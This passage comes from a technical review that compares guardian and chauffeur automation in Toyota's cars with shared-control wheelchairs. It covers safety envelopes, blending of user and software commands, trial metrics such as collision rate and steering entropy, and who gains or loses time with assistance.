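| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 64 m | 39 m |

Above about 66 km/h, a car needs less road to swerve around an obstacle than to stop. A wheelchair at 0.5 m/s stops in about 42 cm, so it never has to swerve to avoid a stationary obstacle.

A car's envelope therefore has to include every state from which a safe manoeuvre is still possible. *Safe Stability Envelopes and Shared Control for Active Vehicle Safety* (2024), from TRI, applies this to skidding by defining the set of states from which at least one control action can still stabilise the car. While the car is moving, it also computes a smaller set that prevents a spin as well. Brown, Funke and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Driving Envelopes for Path Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles*, use one envelope for stability and another for obstacles. Their controller plans the trajectory that best follows a desired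 path while staying inside both. They designed it for an autonomous car's path, but a guardian could use the path implied by the driver's steering.

A wheelchair moving at walking pace indoors mostly does not need the stability envelope. Any envelope it does use still depends on what it perceives and predicts about everything around it, a problem that TRI considers harder in cars than in jets.

Interventions in cars involve the same timing trade-off as control barrier functions on a wheelchair. In *Creating Predictive Haptic Feedback For Obstacle Avoidance*, Balachandran, Brown and colleagues (2015) note that earlier interventions are smoother but interfere more with the driver.

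Blending commands by averaging doesn't by itself make the result safe, so a guardian has to check it against the envelope. The clearance-based averaging that Ezeh and colleagues tested takes effect gradually, as a guardian does, but doesn't guarantee a safe command.

### What became of the programme

In 2019 Toyota planned to make Guardian standard on the e-Palette, a shuttle for fleet operators, as a backup to any company's self-driving system. Toyota also offered Guardian to the rest of the industry. According to the white paper, Guardian would probably bring the safety benefits of automation to drivers sooner than Chauffeur.

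As of 2026, Toyota's *Automated Driving* still describes Guardian as under development, though the white paper counts automatic emergency braking and lane departure alerts, which have been on sale for years, as modest forms of it. In *What We Do*, the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) describes work on coaching performance drivers and on shared control that preserves the driver's original intent as far as possible. According to MOVEMNT's *Human-centred AI and the importance of a user-led autonomous approach* (2026), TRI vice president Avinash Balachandran was still arguing for driver assistance as an alternative to robotaxis.

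Toyota has pursued chauffeur automation through partners. Geo News' *Toyota introduces robotaxi service to rival Tesla, Waymo* reports that Toyota's joint venture with the Chinese company Pony.ai expected to build more than 1,000 robotaxis in 2026. Toyota (2026) announced that it will build electric cars with Waymo's self-driving system in its own plant and start testing them in Japan in 2027. Just Auto reports a plan for the e-Palette to reach Level 4 by fiscal 2027 with software from Tier IV.

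Toyota's plan for private cars borrows from both ideas. Drivers will be able to take their hands off the wheel on ordinary roads from 2028, according to News On Japan's *Toyota Targets Autonomous Driving From 2028*. Clubic's *Toyota veut des voitures capables de presque conduire toutes seules dès 2028* describes a guardrail that applies engineers' rules to block unexpected behaviour by the AI. The guardrail acts as a guardian over the software, while the driver supervises the car, a job Toyota said people do badly when it first argued for Guardian.

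### The case for each

That argument rests on the vigilance decrement, the difficulty people have staying attentive when they monitor for rare events over a long time. Under a guardian, the person steers and the software monitors, which suits both better.

A supervisor who has to take over also needs time to get back into the task. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) studied the first seconds after drivers resumed manual control, when their mental state changes quickly and risk is higher. Its 41 participants, who were 23 years old on average, drove a simulator. The higher risk motivated the study but was not measured in it, so the study supports the guardian argument only weakly. Neither this study nor Toyota's argument shows how often drivers of partly automated cars stop paying attention on real roads.

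Guardian automation can have the same problem, because someone who expects it to step in may take less care, much as some of Xi and Shino's volunteers came to rely on their software.

A guardian can only correct driving that the person is able to do, which is the argument for a chauffeur. Toyota's white paper describes a crash as likely when the difficulty of the situation exceeds the driver's capability at that moment. A guardian covers that gap, which is rare for most licensed drivers. The woman in Rome who kept pushing towards the door frame faced it at an ordinary door, where a guardian would have kept her safe but would not have got her into the room.

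Toyota suggests judging Chauffeur and Guardian by different standards. Chauffeur might have to be significantly safer than an average driver before society accepts it, while Guardian might only have to "do no harm", on average and as often as possible. In Toyota's 2026 announcement, Waymo's co-chief executive claims, using the company's own figure, that its cars are up to 20 times safer than human drivers for serious crash injuries where it operates. On a wheelchair, "do no harm" also has to cover false stops and stalls at doorways, which can keep users from going where they want to go.

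### Where cars and wheelchairs differ

| | Car | Wheelchair indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and stopping distance | 64 m from 30 m/s | 0.42 m from 0.5 m/s |
| Structure of the space | Lanes, signs and traffic rules | Open floor, furniture and doorways |
| Destination | Often entered into a navigation system | Usually unstated, and may change on the way |
| Contact | A failure | Sometimes part of the task |
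| Person in the seat | Licensed, and expected to be able to take over | May be unable to take over |

A wheelchair's low speed gives its user less extra time than one might expect. The chair in the test cases reaches the wall in four seconds, while car drivers are often only about two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The low speed does make it easier to stop safely, since stopping a chair in a room is usually only a nuisance, while stopping a car in a motorway lane is itself dangerous.

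Lanes also make goal inference much easier. Over the next few seconds, a car will probably stay in its lane or move to one beside it, and the driver can signal a lane change with the indicator. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019) points out that assistive robots move with much less structure and may have no explicit goal.

*Dreaming to Assist* (DeCastro, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes a racing assistant that has to distinguish only two goals. It infers whether the driver wants to overtake the car ahead or stay behind it or, in another version, whether the driver wants to pass on the left or the right. It then adds its own steering, throttle and braking to the driver's. Training rewards the assistant for avoiding collisions, staying on the track and helping with the inferred goal, and penalises it for large interventions. Drivers with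 the assistant outperformed drivers alone and drivers with several other forms of help.

Those drivers were simulated, though, and the opposing cars replayed recorded laps without reacting. DeCastro and colleagues also kept each driver's objective fixed during a training run. A wheelchair user who changes destination from the door to the desk breaks that assumption, and the desk may not be among the listed goals.

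A car's software can treat nearly all contact as unsafe. Wheelchair users sometimes want contact, so wheelchair designers can't copy a car's safety envelope unchanged.

The last difference matters most for who should be in charge. Level 2 needs a person who can take over, and a licence is at least some evidence of that ability. Wheelchair users don't have to pass an equivalent test, and a user may have been given a smart chair because they can't drive reliably. If such a chair drives itself, it has to handle its own failures. It can often do so by stopping, but this strands a user who can't drive the rest of the way.

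### Testing the comparison

Safeguarding is the closest match to guardian automation, but wheelchair designers often let the guardian do much less than Toyota does. The safety layer in Chandra and colleagues' AVD can only stop the chair, so it could not move the user out of the path of a car.

A wheelchair that is given a destination resembles chauffeur automation and has similar limits. Level 4 vehicles usually operate only in restricted conditions, such as mapped streets or fair weather, and the Imperial College chair drives only along recorded paths. The CoNav Chair fits the comparison less well because its user can adjust the route with the joystick at any time. The user also has to notice if the software picks a poor route, which makes them a supervisor again.

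Blending and belief planning fall between guardian and chauffeur automation, because the software helps steer even when no crash is near. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) describes blending as the dominant approach to shared control, ahead of switching between the driver and the software. The most familiar form in cars is lane-keeping that tugs at the steering wheel.

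Here the blending happens through forces on the steering. In the simulator used for *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020), the driver's torque and the guidance torque both act on the steering, and the driver can always override the guidance by pushing harder. *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control* (2024) gives the guidance an authority level λ, which changes how stiffly it pulls towards the lane centre.

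Treating both parties as springs shows how this relates to a blending weight. Suppose the driver's arms pull the wheel towards angle θ_d with stiffness K_d, and the guidance pulls it towards θ_a with stiffness λK. Ignoring the forces from the road, the wheel settles where the pulls balance:

θ = (K_d·θ_d + λK·θ_a) / (K_d + λK)

This is a weighted average with α = λK/(K_d + λK). If the driver and the automation are equally stiff, α is 0.5. A driver who tenses their arms to three times that stiffness lowers α to 0.25 at once, without pressing a button or waiting for the software to update its estimate.

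On a wheelchair, the same arrangement would give stronger users more control. A user whose hand was a quarter as stiff as the guidance would face an α of 0.8 however much they wanted to go to the desk. A forceful spasm could also overpower the guidance when the user wanted to go to the door.

### What each field can borrow

Some ideas have already moved between cars and wheelchairs. Naser, Dorhout and colleagues at MIT, with funding from TRI, converted a Prius into a research car for parallel autonomy, in which software runs alongside the driver and changes their input as little as safety allows. Researchers had already used the same least-deviation rule to steer a wheelchair.

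Wheelchair designers could borrow the car's indicator, which would mark a turn as deliberate, as a mode switch does, but without changing the chair's mode. They could also borrow a way to make corrections easier to feel. *The Virtual Wheel Concept for Supportive Steering Feedback During Active Steering Interventions* (2014) describes using a motor to apply torque at the driver's hands that supports the correction, in cars whose steering wheel has no mechanical link to the road wheels. A wheelchair joystick has no mechanical link to the chair's wheels either, so a motorised one could lean the way the chair is turning.

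The broader envelope used in cars is useful in the few places where stopping a wheelchair isn't safe, such as the middle of a road crossing. There, a wheelchair guardian would need the authority to finish the crossing, and its designers would have to accept the risk of moving a person who had let go of the joystick.

Car designers could learn most from wheelchair research on individual users. Pratt described Guardian as "giving dad his keys back", and a father with a tremor or slower reactions doesn't drive like the healthy young adults in most of these simulator studies. Personal error models, such as the one Gopinath and colleagues built for sip-and-puff users, could help a car tell his usual wobble from an intended lane change.

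Researchers in both fields also want assistance to teach. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which uses forces on the steering wheel to teach advanced driving, had 48 participants with an average age of 23, 37 of whom had driven a race car or go-kart. A method that works for them would need to be tested again with wheelchair users who are learning to get through doorways, particularly to see whether they keep the skill once the help is removed.

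Crash evidence from cars doesn't apply to wheelchairs, or vice versa. A robotaxi's record on mapped streets doesn't show how often a wheelchair will hit a table leg, and a wheelchair's crash-free record at walking pace doesn't show that its software could protect anyone at 108 km/h.

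## How shared-control wheelchairs are measured

Trials of shared-control wheelchairs record how safely and quickly the chair moves, how hard the user works at steering, how much attention driving takes, and how far the chair's motion departs from the user's command. Most of the measures are simple ratios or averages:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Collision rate | 100 × collisions / metres driven |
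| Minimum clearance | Smallest distance to any obstacle during the run |
| Time to contact | Distance to the obstacle ahead / speed towards it |
| Time ratio | Shortest possible time / time taken |
| Path ratio | Shortest drivable path / path driven |
| Inputs per minute | 60 × joystick inputs / seconds taken |
| Neglect rate | Time spent on another task / time taken |
| Command gap | Average of ‖û − q‖² over the run |

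In the last row, q is the user's command and û is the command the motors execute. Ghorbel and colleagues calculate the shortest possible time at the chair's maximum speed, so careful drivers score low. Their participants averaged about 40 percent both with and without help.

### Collisions and speed

Collision counts depend on what researchers define as a collision. Leblong and colleagues counted a contact with the walls of their circuit only if two occupational therapists both recorded it, and neither therapist knew whether the assistance was on. This rule excludes doubtful contacts, but also real ones that only one therapist saw. Carlson and Demiris distinguished head-on collisions, which involve the footplate or front castors, from clipping an obstacle with a drive wheel or the side of the chair. Head-on collisions added more to the completion time because the driver had to back up. Deliberate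 contact, such as pushing a door open, needs a separate category so that it isn't counted as a driving error.

Time to contact is a better basis for a near-miss threshold than clearance. At a distance of 20 cm, a chair approaching a desk at 0.05 m/s is four seconds from contact, while one heading for a doorpost at 0.5 m/s is 0.4 seconds away.

A collision count is misleading without the chair's speed. Suppose a driver notices a table leg 60 cm ahead and takes half a second to react, and the chair brakes at 0.3 m/s². At 0.5 m/s the chair needs 67 cm to stop and hits the leg. At 0.4 m/s it needs 47 cm and stops in time. If a trial compared an ordinary chair at 0.5 m/s with a smart chair whose software only held the speed to 0.4 m/s, the smart chair would have fewer collisions. It would also take 125 seconds to cover 50 m instead of 100, and a therapist could have achieved the same result by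 changing a speed setting. Counting collisions per minute makes this worse, because two collisions over the 50 m come to 1.2 per minute at 0.5 m/s but 0.96 at 0.4 m/s.

An unassisted comparison run, capped at the assisted chair's average speed, controls for the effect of speed. Leblong and colleagues write in their abstract that their module improves safety without reducing speed, but in their results the assisted runs took significantly longer on two of the three circuits, by about 2 and 5 seconds.

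### Steering effort

Sorrento and colleagues count a joystick movement each time the stick moves more than 5 percent of its range from the centre, so a driver who holds the stick forward and weaves constantly makes only one movement. Carlson and Demiris instead measure jerk, the rate at which the stick's acceleration changes, which captures weaving.

Steering entropy measures how unpredictable the steering is. Ghorbel and colleagues calculate it in five steps:

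1. The software predicts each joystick reading from the three before it, J₁ being the most recent: 2.5·J₁ − 2·J₂ + 0.5·J₃. This continues the stick's recent movement smoothly.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get the error.
3. It finds r, the distance from zero within which 90 percent of the errors lie.
4. It sorts the errors into bins whose edges are multiples of r, and finds the share p of errors in each bin.
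5. It computes H = −Σ p·log(p), with the number of bins as the base of the logarithm, so H lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are five bins, with edges at −2r, −r, r and 2r. In an easy drive, the bins might hold 1, 4, 90, 4 and 1 percent of the values, which gives H = 0.28. In a harder drive with the same r, they might hold 5, 10, 70, 10 and 5 percent, which gives H = 0.63.

The value of r has to come from a baseline drive and stay fixed. If the software recalculates it for each drive, 90 percent of the errors always fall in the middle bin, and the harder drive scores about the same as the easy one. Ghorbel and colleagues describe r as a reference for each individual, but they report a different r for the same driver in each control mode. One driver's r was larger with assistance, which they interpret as less smooth steering, yet every participant's entropy was lower with assistance. If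 they did recalculate r, the entropies with and without assistance aren't comparable.

A tremor raises both jerk and entropy, even when the user finds the drive easy. These measures can be used to compare a user's assisted and unassisted driving, but they are a poor way to rank users against each other.

### Attention, agreement and opinion

To measure a driver's spare attention, researchers add a second task. Ghorbel and colleagues used mental arithmetic. They set its difficulty with a two-minute test beforehand, in which people had five seconds per question to choose among four answers. Those who got half or fewer right received one-digit sums. While driving, participants answered without a time limit. The researchers counted answers per minute and calculated the neglect rate, which averaged 88 percent in ordinary joystick driving. Participants were steering and adding at once, so this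 rate can't be the share of time they ignored the driving.

Carlson and Demiris mounted a tablet on the chair to measure how much attention driving takes. A quarter of its screen turned white at random moments, and the driver pressed the matching button on a game controller. Slower reactions and more wrong buttons indicate that driving takes more attention. The participants steered with the right hand and pressed buttons with the left, which many wheelchair users cannot do, although some of them could answer aloud.

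An eye tracker recorded where the drivers looked. The measure is the standard deviation of their points of gaze, horizontally and vertically. In this test, a smaller spread meant that the driver could keep looking at the game on the screen. In a test without a screen, a small spread could instead come from a driver staring anxiously at a doorpost.

Freeing the user's attention helps only while the chair is going the right way, because a user absorbed in something else will take longer to notice a wrong turn.

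The command gap measures agreement by averaging the penalty term from Ghorbel and colleagues' planner over a drive. Forward speed and turning rate have different units, so the researcher has to choose how to weight them. The gap also doesn't distinguish help from interference, since overriding a spasm can produce the same number as overriding a decision to go to the desk.

Questionnaires measure what logs can't, such as whether the user felt in control. Ghorbel and colleagues asked separately about control, obedience to commands, speed, precision, safety and preference, so a participant could rate the chair as safe without preferring it. Leblong and colleagues used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, and the USE questionnaire on usability. Their experienced drivers rated ease of learning at 6.5 or more on a seven-point scale both with the module on and with it off,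 so the module had almost no room to improve that score.

Ratings vary between people for reasons unrelated to the chair. Carlson and Demiris found no significant trend when they compared ratings across participants, but when they compared each person's two ratings, they found that people had to concentrate harder without assistance.

### The Wheelchair Skills Test

The Wheelchair Skills Test is a standard observed test of everyday skills. The powered version has 25 skills and takes about 30 minutes, according to a clinician summary by SCIRE Project (2022) that the project has since updated. The tester scores each skill from 0 (fail) to 3 (advanced pass). In the questionnaire version, SCIRE Project's *WST 5.0 Form for Powered Wheelchairs* (2018), users answer "Can you do it?" for each skill.

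The test has changed over the years, and version 5.4 was current in August 2024. Ghorbel and colleagues adapted version 4.2.1, with scores from 0 to 2, and Sorrento and colleagues used version 4.1, which had 32 tasks. Total scores from these versions are therefore not directly comparable.

Many of the skills, such as charging the battery or transferring between the chair and the ground, don't involve the driving software, so the useful ones for shared control are those that need manoeuvring. Sorrento and colleagues chose six: reversing 5 m, turning 90 degrees forwards and backwards, turning 180 degrees on the spot, moving sideways between two walls, and getting through a hinged door. The number of joystick movements differed between experienced drivers and novices only in the 180-degree turn and the sideways manoeuvre. The experienced drivers were also faster at several tasks, partly because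 they used their normal indoor speed setting while the novices had to use the lowest one.

Ghorbel and colleagues added tasks that require a longer route, such as reaching a point behind a large obstacle. They also added parking 20 cm from a table or wall, which tests whether the safety margin lets the user get close. They replaced the hinged-door task with driving through a door 1 m wide, which is easier to stage. However, the hinged door is the skill closest to the case where the user wants contact, since in Sorrento and colleagues' version the user pushes the door open, drives through and pushes it closed.

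### Circuits, simulators and ISO standards

A purpose-built circuit puts every driver in the same situations. Leblong and colleagues built three circuits from flexible plastic walls that move when the chair hits them. They based the tasks partly on a survey of 350 professionals who train wheelchair drivers. In the hardest circuit, the narrowest passages were 75 cm wide and the chair was 62 cm wide. The other two circuits were too easy to show a difference for experienced drivers.

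Carlson and Demiris used a real office instead of a maze-like course, citing findings that such courses don't always work well for evaluating wheelchairs. The office's narrowest doorway was 10 cm wider than the wheelchair. An office is closer to daily life, but other laboratories can't rebuild it. Test circuits are also hard to copy because published descriptions often lack the necessary detail, as Leblong and colleagues note.

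Simulators let researchers stage dangerous situations without hurting anyone, and Ghorbel and colleagues regard simulation as an essential first step. But a driver in a stationary seat doesn't feel the chair stop or swing round, so a simulator can't show whether an intervention would startle someone or set off a spasm.

The ISO 7176 series covers wheelchairs as machines, including their stability, braking, maximum speed and control electronics. A safeguarding system needs the results of the braking and speed tests, but those tests don't measure how well software shares control with a user.

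ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. Its 2014 edition included robots that carry people, but the draft of its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), removes those clauses, leaving no requirements for transporting people. The draft also excludes robots that are medical devices, as powered wheelchairs usually are. A wheelchair designer could still voluntarily use its clauses on autonomous decisions and navigation. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025, and it was still in the approval phase in June 2026.

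### What the protocols leave out

Trials of shared-control wheelchairs often leave out the people the chairs are meant for. Carlson and Demiris explain that it is hard to recruit enough wheelchair users for statistically significant results, so they tested 21 able-bodied people and one wheelchair user. Leblong and colleagues recruited 23 wheelchair users, but for ethical reasons chose only people who had no difficulty driving and would stay in control if the assistance module failed. Both choices are reasonable for a first trial, but the results come from people who have the least to gain from the chair's help and are the best at correcting its mistakes.

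Samples are small. Leblong and colleagues list earlier trials with four children with cerebral palsy, seven people with impaired vision and five older people with cognitive impairment. Small samples make it especially hard to estimate how often rare events such as collisions happen. The eight people who drove SmartWheeler completed 80 tasks with assistance and had no collisions. Even if those tasks were independent, the true collision rate could be as high as 3.7 percent per task, or about five collisions a week for someone who does 20 such tasks a day.

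Sessions are also short. Carlson and Demiris's participants each spent about 40 minutes on the whole experiment and drove laps of roughly half a minute. Forty minutes is too short to show whether people learn to anticipate the chair, come to rely on it or switch it off.

Practice affects the results of whichever condition comes second. Carlson and Demiris had odd-numbered participants start with assistance and even-numbered ones without it, which balances the effect across the group but doesn't remove it if participants learn more from one condition than the other. Ghorbel and colleagues trained each participant in only one mode, and those who trained with assistance later needed fewer inputs when driving with it than the others did.

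Without a common benchmark, laboratories use different chairs, courses, baselines and definitions of a collision. A 60 percent reduction in collisions at one laboratory therefore can't be compared with a 40 percent reduction at another.

The most serious omission is that none of the wheelchair trials described so far deliberately tested wrong guesses about the goal. They gave the software the right goal, gave it none, or left its errors to chance. When researchers leave errors to chance, they may see very few, and they can't compare two arbitration schemes on the same mistakes. Trials can control these errors, as Dragan and Srinivasa did in their robot arm experiment by making the robot's initial prediction wrong in half the tasks.

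### A trial with scripted wrong goals

A wheelchair version could use the room from the test cases, with foam doorposts, a light desk and a researcher holding a stop switch. Each participant would make 40 runs per control scheme, spread over several days:

1. Before each run, a card tells the participant whether to go to the door or the desk.
2. In 8 randomly chosen runs, the software starts with a belief of 0.9 in the wrong goal. It then updates normally, so the user's steering can correct it.
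3. In 8 other runs, the software starts with the right goal but adds a one-second push of 30 degrees to the joystick signal, imitating a slip.
4. In the remaining 24 runs, the goal is right and there is no disturbance.
5. The participant does a spoken second task throughout, so that they aren't simply waiting for an error.

The trial needs simulated joystick slips because, without them, a chair that always obeyed the joystick would score best despite giving no help to a person with spasms. It also needs an unassisted condition at a matched speed, with the order of conditions balanced across participants.

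The time to regain control runs from the user's first command away from the wrong goal until the chair has moved within 10 degrees of the user's commanded direction for one second. If that never happens, the researchers record a failure and where the chair ended up. They also record collisions, near misses and uses of the stop or override button.

Distance travelled the wrong way needs a careful definition. A chair heading for the door is still getting closer to a desk 30 degrees to the left, so simply adding up movement away from the desk would give zero for most of the approach. A better measure is

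extra distance = distance driven + shortest path still to go − shortest path at the start

With the desk against the wall, the shortest path at the start is 2.31 m. If the chair drives straight ahead until the user regains control, and turning costs nothing, the result is:

| User regains control | Driven | Still to go | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 0.6 m | 0.60 m | 1.81 m | 0.10 m |
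| In the doorway | 2.00 m | 1.15 m | 0.84 m |
| 1 m beyond the doorway | 3.00 m | 2.15 m | 2.84 m |

A correction in the first second adds almost nothing to the journey, but one made after the wheelchair has gone through the doorway more than doubles it, and the user may also have to reverse through the door.

Like Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, the trial would also give a break-even error rate, here the one at which assistance stops saving time. If a right guess saves S seconds on average and a wrong one costs B seconds, the two balance when the share of wrong guesses is

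w = S / (S + B)

The researchers would then compare w with the error rate in everyday driving, which they would have to measure separately by asking users where they had meant to go.

One wrong run in five is probably a higher error rate than a usable chair would have, and it could make participants unusually watchful. A second group could drive with one wrong run in 20. That group would need about four times as many runs to get the same number of errors, but its reaction times would be closer to those of users who have learned to trust their chair.

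## Which drivers are helped and which are slowed

Simpson and colleagues, who built NavChair, report that in their experience assistance with a standard joystick tends to improve the driving of people who have difficulty with a powered chair and to hinder people who have none. If so, clinicians should fit the software only for people who drive badly. But the only driver in the timed trials was able-bodied, so the trials could show only the hindrance. The team's evidence for the improvement was an informal session with one potential user and the opinions of clinicians.

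Later researchers compared assisted and unassisted driving in larger groups:

| Drivers | Chair and course | Driving time with help | Collisions without and with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 able-bodied person | NavChair, slalom | 32% longer | Not given |
| 1 able-bodied person | NavChair, empty hallway | 98% or 145% longer, depending on the mode | Not given |
| 8 able-bodied people | SmartWheeler, ten tasks with mental arithmetic | Longer for 6, unchanged for 1, shorter for 1 | 18 and 0 |
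| 21 able-bodied people | Office circuit with a reaction game | 11% longer | 16 people collided without help; 1 collision with it |
| 1 experienced wheelchair user | Office circuit with a reaction game | Slightly shorter | 2 and 0 |
| 21 able-bodied people, 20 of them new to wheelchairs | CoNav Chair, obstructed corridor | 21% shorter | 27 and 18 |
| 23 experienced wheelchair users | Collision-avoidance add-on, hardest of three circuits | 3% longer | 46 and 15 |

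Collisions fell in every trial where researchers counted them. Driving took longer in most of the trials, and many of the drivers were both safer and slower.

### Where the extra time comes from

NavChair's driver took 4.6 seconds to travel down an empty hallway without assistance, 9.13 seconds in wall-following mode and 11.27 seconds in general obstacle avoidance. The 11.27 seconds overstates the delay because he held the joystick at 45 degrees to the wall in those runs, which a competent driver wouldn't do. In the slalom, which is a fairer comparison, multiplying average speed by average time gives a path of about 5.4 m without assistance and 5.7 m with it. The longer path explains roughly a fifth of the extra time, and lower speed explains the rest.

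Simpson and colleagues give the same main reason, that assistance tends to reduce the chair's speed. Their other reason is the sonar's limited precision. By combining readings, NavChair could locate an obstacle to within about 5 degrees. At a distance of 1 m, a 5-degree error shifts a doorpost by 9 cm, which is the chair's entire clearance on each side in an 81 cm doorway. The software needs a safety margin to cover that error, but a skilled driver who can see the post doesn't.

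Wide margins make an approach take longer because a chair that slows smoothly spends the most time on the last few centimetres. Suppose a chair moving at 0.5 m/s is 1.25 m from a desk, and its user wants to stop 30 cm away. A driver who brakes at 0.3 m/s² as late as possible stops there in 2.7 seconds. Under the gradual rule described earlier, v ≤ 0.5(d − m), where d is the distance to the obstacle and m is the margin, the same approach takes 4.0 seconds with a 15 cm margin and 6.0 seconds with a 25 cm margin.

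Better sensors reduce the spare width a chair needs but don't remove all of the delay. Carlson and Demiris point out that NavChair needed 18 cm of spare width to get through a gap 70 percent of the time. Their own chair, which used a laser scanner, got through an office doorway with 10 cm to spare, but their drivers averaged 32.6 seconds per lap without help and took 3.7 seconds longer with it.

The rule for combining commands explains part of this delay. Once the software is confident of the user's target, it sets the speed in proportion to

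‖stick‖ × cos(angle between the stick and the software's path)

where ‖stick‖ is how far the user pushes the joystick, as a fraction of its full travel. If the two directions agree, the chair goes as fast as the user asks. At a disagreement of 30 degrees it goes at 87 percent of that speed, at 60 degrees at half, and at 90 degrees it stops. Carlson and Demiris chose this rule for safety, so that the chair never goes faster than the user wants. As a result, a driver can save time only by avoiding mistakes. The three participants who were faster with help had all lost time without it by hitting something head-on and having to reverse.

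Keeping the user involved can also be slower than leaving the driving to the software. In *Integrating Human Inputs with Autonomous Behaviors on an Intelligent Wheelchair Platform*, Parikh and colleagues report benefits from combining person and machine, and describe experiments in which 50 people used a wheelchair in manual, autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. But Carlson and Demiris note that in a usability study by the same research group, people took longer in the semi-autonomous mode than in the other two.

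The CoNav Chair is the exception, because shared control made its drivers faster on average. Xu and colleagues measured average times of 92.1 seconds with manual control and 72.5 seconds with shared control, almost the same as the 72.8 seconds the chair took driving itself. Its software sets the pace, so a hesitant beginner can travel faster than they would dare to drive themselves. The slowest manual run took 183 seconds and the slowest shared run 82, which suggests that slow drivers gained the most.

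These times also slightly overstate the benefit of shared control. Xu and colleagues left out nine runs in which a collision stopped the participant just short of the finish. Five of these were shared-control runs and two were manual. Every participant also used shared control last, so practice may have helped. The fall from 27 collisions to 18 with shared control was not statistically significant. Shared control was significantly safer only when compared with the chair driving itself, which led to 158 collisions.

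### Do the worst drivers gain the most?

SmartWheeler's results for individual drivers seem to support the NavChair team. Ghorbel and colleagues report how close each person came to the fastest possible time, and from this one can estimate how much help changed their driving time:

| Driver | Collisions without help | Approximate change in time with help |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +13% |
| C | 0 | +8% |
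| E | 0 | +3% |
| F | 0 | +30% |
| B | 2 | +41% |
| D | 4 | +25% |
| H | 5 | None |
| G | 7 | −28% |

Assistance slowed everyone except the two people who collided most. Driver G had several collisions early in the manual runs and then drove much more cautiously, so part of G's gain came from not having to be so careful. Drivers B and D lost a good deal of time but together avoided six collisions, so whether assistance helped them depends on how serious a collision is.

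In the larger trial, Leblong and colleagues reported collisions for every participant. The 23 drivers had spinal cord injuries, multiple sclerosis, cerebral palsy and other neurological conditions, and all of them used a powered chair as their main way of getting around. They drove each circuit three times with the add-on and three times without it, in random order, and neither they nor the therapists knew when it was on. On the hardest circuit, the average fell from 2.0 collisions per person without the add-on to 0.65 with it. Eleven people had fewer collisions with help, seven had the same number and five had more.

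Sorting these drivers by their unassisted results gives a striking pattern:

| Collisions without help | Drivers | Total without help | Total with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 or 2 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 or more | 7 | 36 | 2 |

Poor drivers seem to improve enormously with assistance and good drivers to get worse, as the NavChair team claimed, but much of this pattern would appear even if assistance had the same effect on everyone. Collisions are partly bad luck, so a person who had an unlucky set of unassisted runs will usually do better in the next set, whatever the software does. This effect is called regression to the mean. In addition, a driver who had no collisions without assistance can only stay the same or get worse.

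Grouping the drivers by something other than the result being compared gives a fairer test. Two weeks before the hardest circuit, the same people drove an easy one, and seven of them collided there when driving without help. On the hardest circuit, those seven averaged 2.0 collisions without help and 0.7 with it. The other sixteen averaged 2.0 and 0.6, so the two groups benefited about equally.

This doesn't refute the NavChair team either. The people who collided on the easy circuit were no worse than the others on the hard one, so a few laps of an easy course may be a poor measure of skill. But neither this trial nor SmartWheeler's eight-person trial can establish that the gain depends on how well someone drives. To establish that, researchers would have to measure skill beforehand, on separate runs, and include people who drive badly.

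It is also unclear why five experienced drivers had more collisions with help than without it. They had only five minutes to get used to the add-on, and a chair that steers itself around a wall could unsettle someone who has spent years judging clearances by eye. If that is the reason, the extra collisions should disappear with practice, but the trial was too short to test this.

### Drivers who are doing something else

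Powered wheelchair users often do something else while they drive. Carlson and Demiris cite a survey of 111 older users, 87 percent of whom took their chairs shopping, where they have to steer and search the shelves at the same time. Carlson and Demiris therefore gave the drivers in their experiments a second task.

*Increasing robotic wheelchair safety with collaborative control* (2010) reported the group's first experiment of this kind, in which a distracting task caused most participants to crash when they drove unassisted. With help, they drove safely and did better at the task. The later office study confirmed this with 21 people, who drove laps while pressing buttons in response to a screen. Sixteen of them hit something without help, but with help there was only one collision, caused by a broken bearing in a front castor.

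Help made the second task easier mainly where driving was hard. It cut reaction times from 706 to 521 milliseconds in doorways and from 531 to 470 in open areas, but only the improvement in doorways was statistically significant. Participants also pressed the wrong button less often, in 6.6 percent of cases instead of 9.2. SmartWheeler's drivers improved similarly, answering 14.8 sums a minute with help and 12.7 without.

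From results like these, Carlson and Demiris conclude that even proficient drivers benefit from help when they are busy or inattentive. This is plausible, but the office study is weak evidence for it. Every recorded lap included the reaction game, so without an undistracted lap for comparison, the collisions could have come from the distraction, the narrow doorways or the drivers' inexperience. Each driver had only a few minutes of practice.

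The evidence in that study that assistance helps proficient drivers therefore comes mainly from one woman with arthritis and a chronic pain condition, who used a powered chair for shopping and longer trips. Without help she had two minor crashes. She turned too early out of one doorway and caught a drive wheel on the frame, and she approached another too fast and bumped it with the footplate. With help she had no crashes, and her reaction time away from doorways fell from 1,032 to 541 milliseconds. She found the assisted chair easier to manoeuvre, which she had not expected. But the test chair had a speed limit and didn't allow sudden changes of direction, so it handled differently from her own, which may have contributed to both crashes.

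Some evidence also suggests that assistance can demand attention. In *Using Visual Attention to Evaluate Collaborative Control Architectures for Human Robot Interaction*, Carlson and Demiris (2009) tracked drivers' eyes and found that their gaze shifted more often, and in a more chaotic pattern, when the chair was helping. They had expected assisted drivers to need to look around less. They concluded that users need support in forming a correct mental model of the chair, the lack of which leads to mode confusion.

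In the office study the result was reversed. With help, drivers' gaze spread 16 percent less horizontally and 18 percent less vertically, and for the woman with arthritis it spread more than 40 percent less in both directions. Carlson and Demiris suggest that people had become more comfortable because the chair could now avoid obstacles by itself. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns how often and how erratically the eyes move and the other how widely they range. A driver who makes many small glances around the screen would score high on the first and low on the second. Some drivers in the office study still moved their eyes slightly more with help as they approached a doorway.

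### People who cannot drive without help

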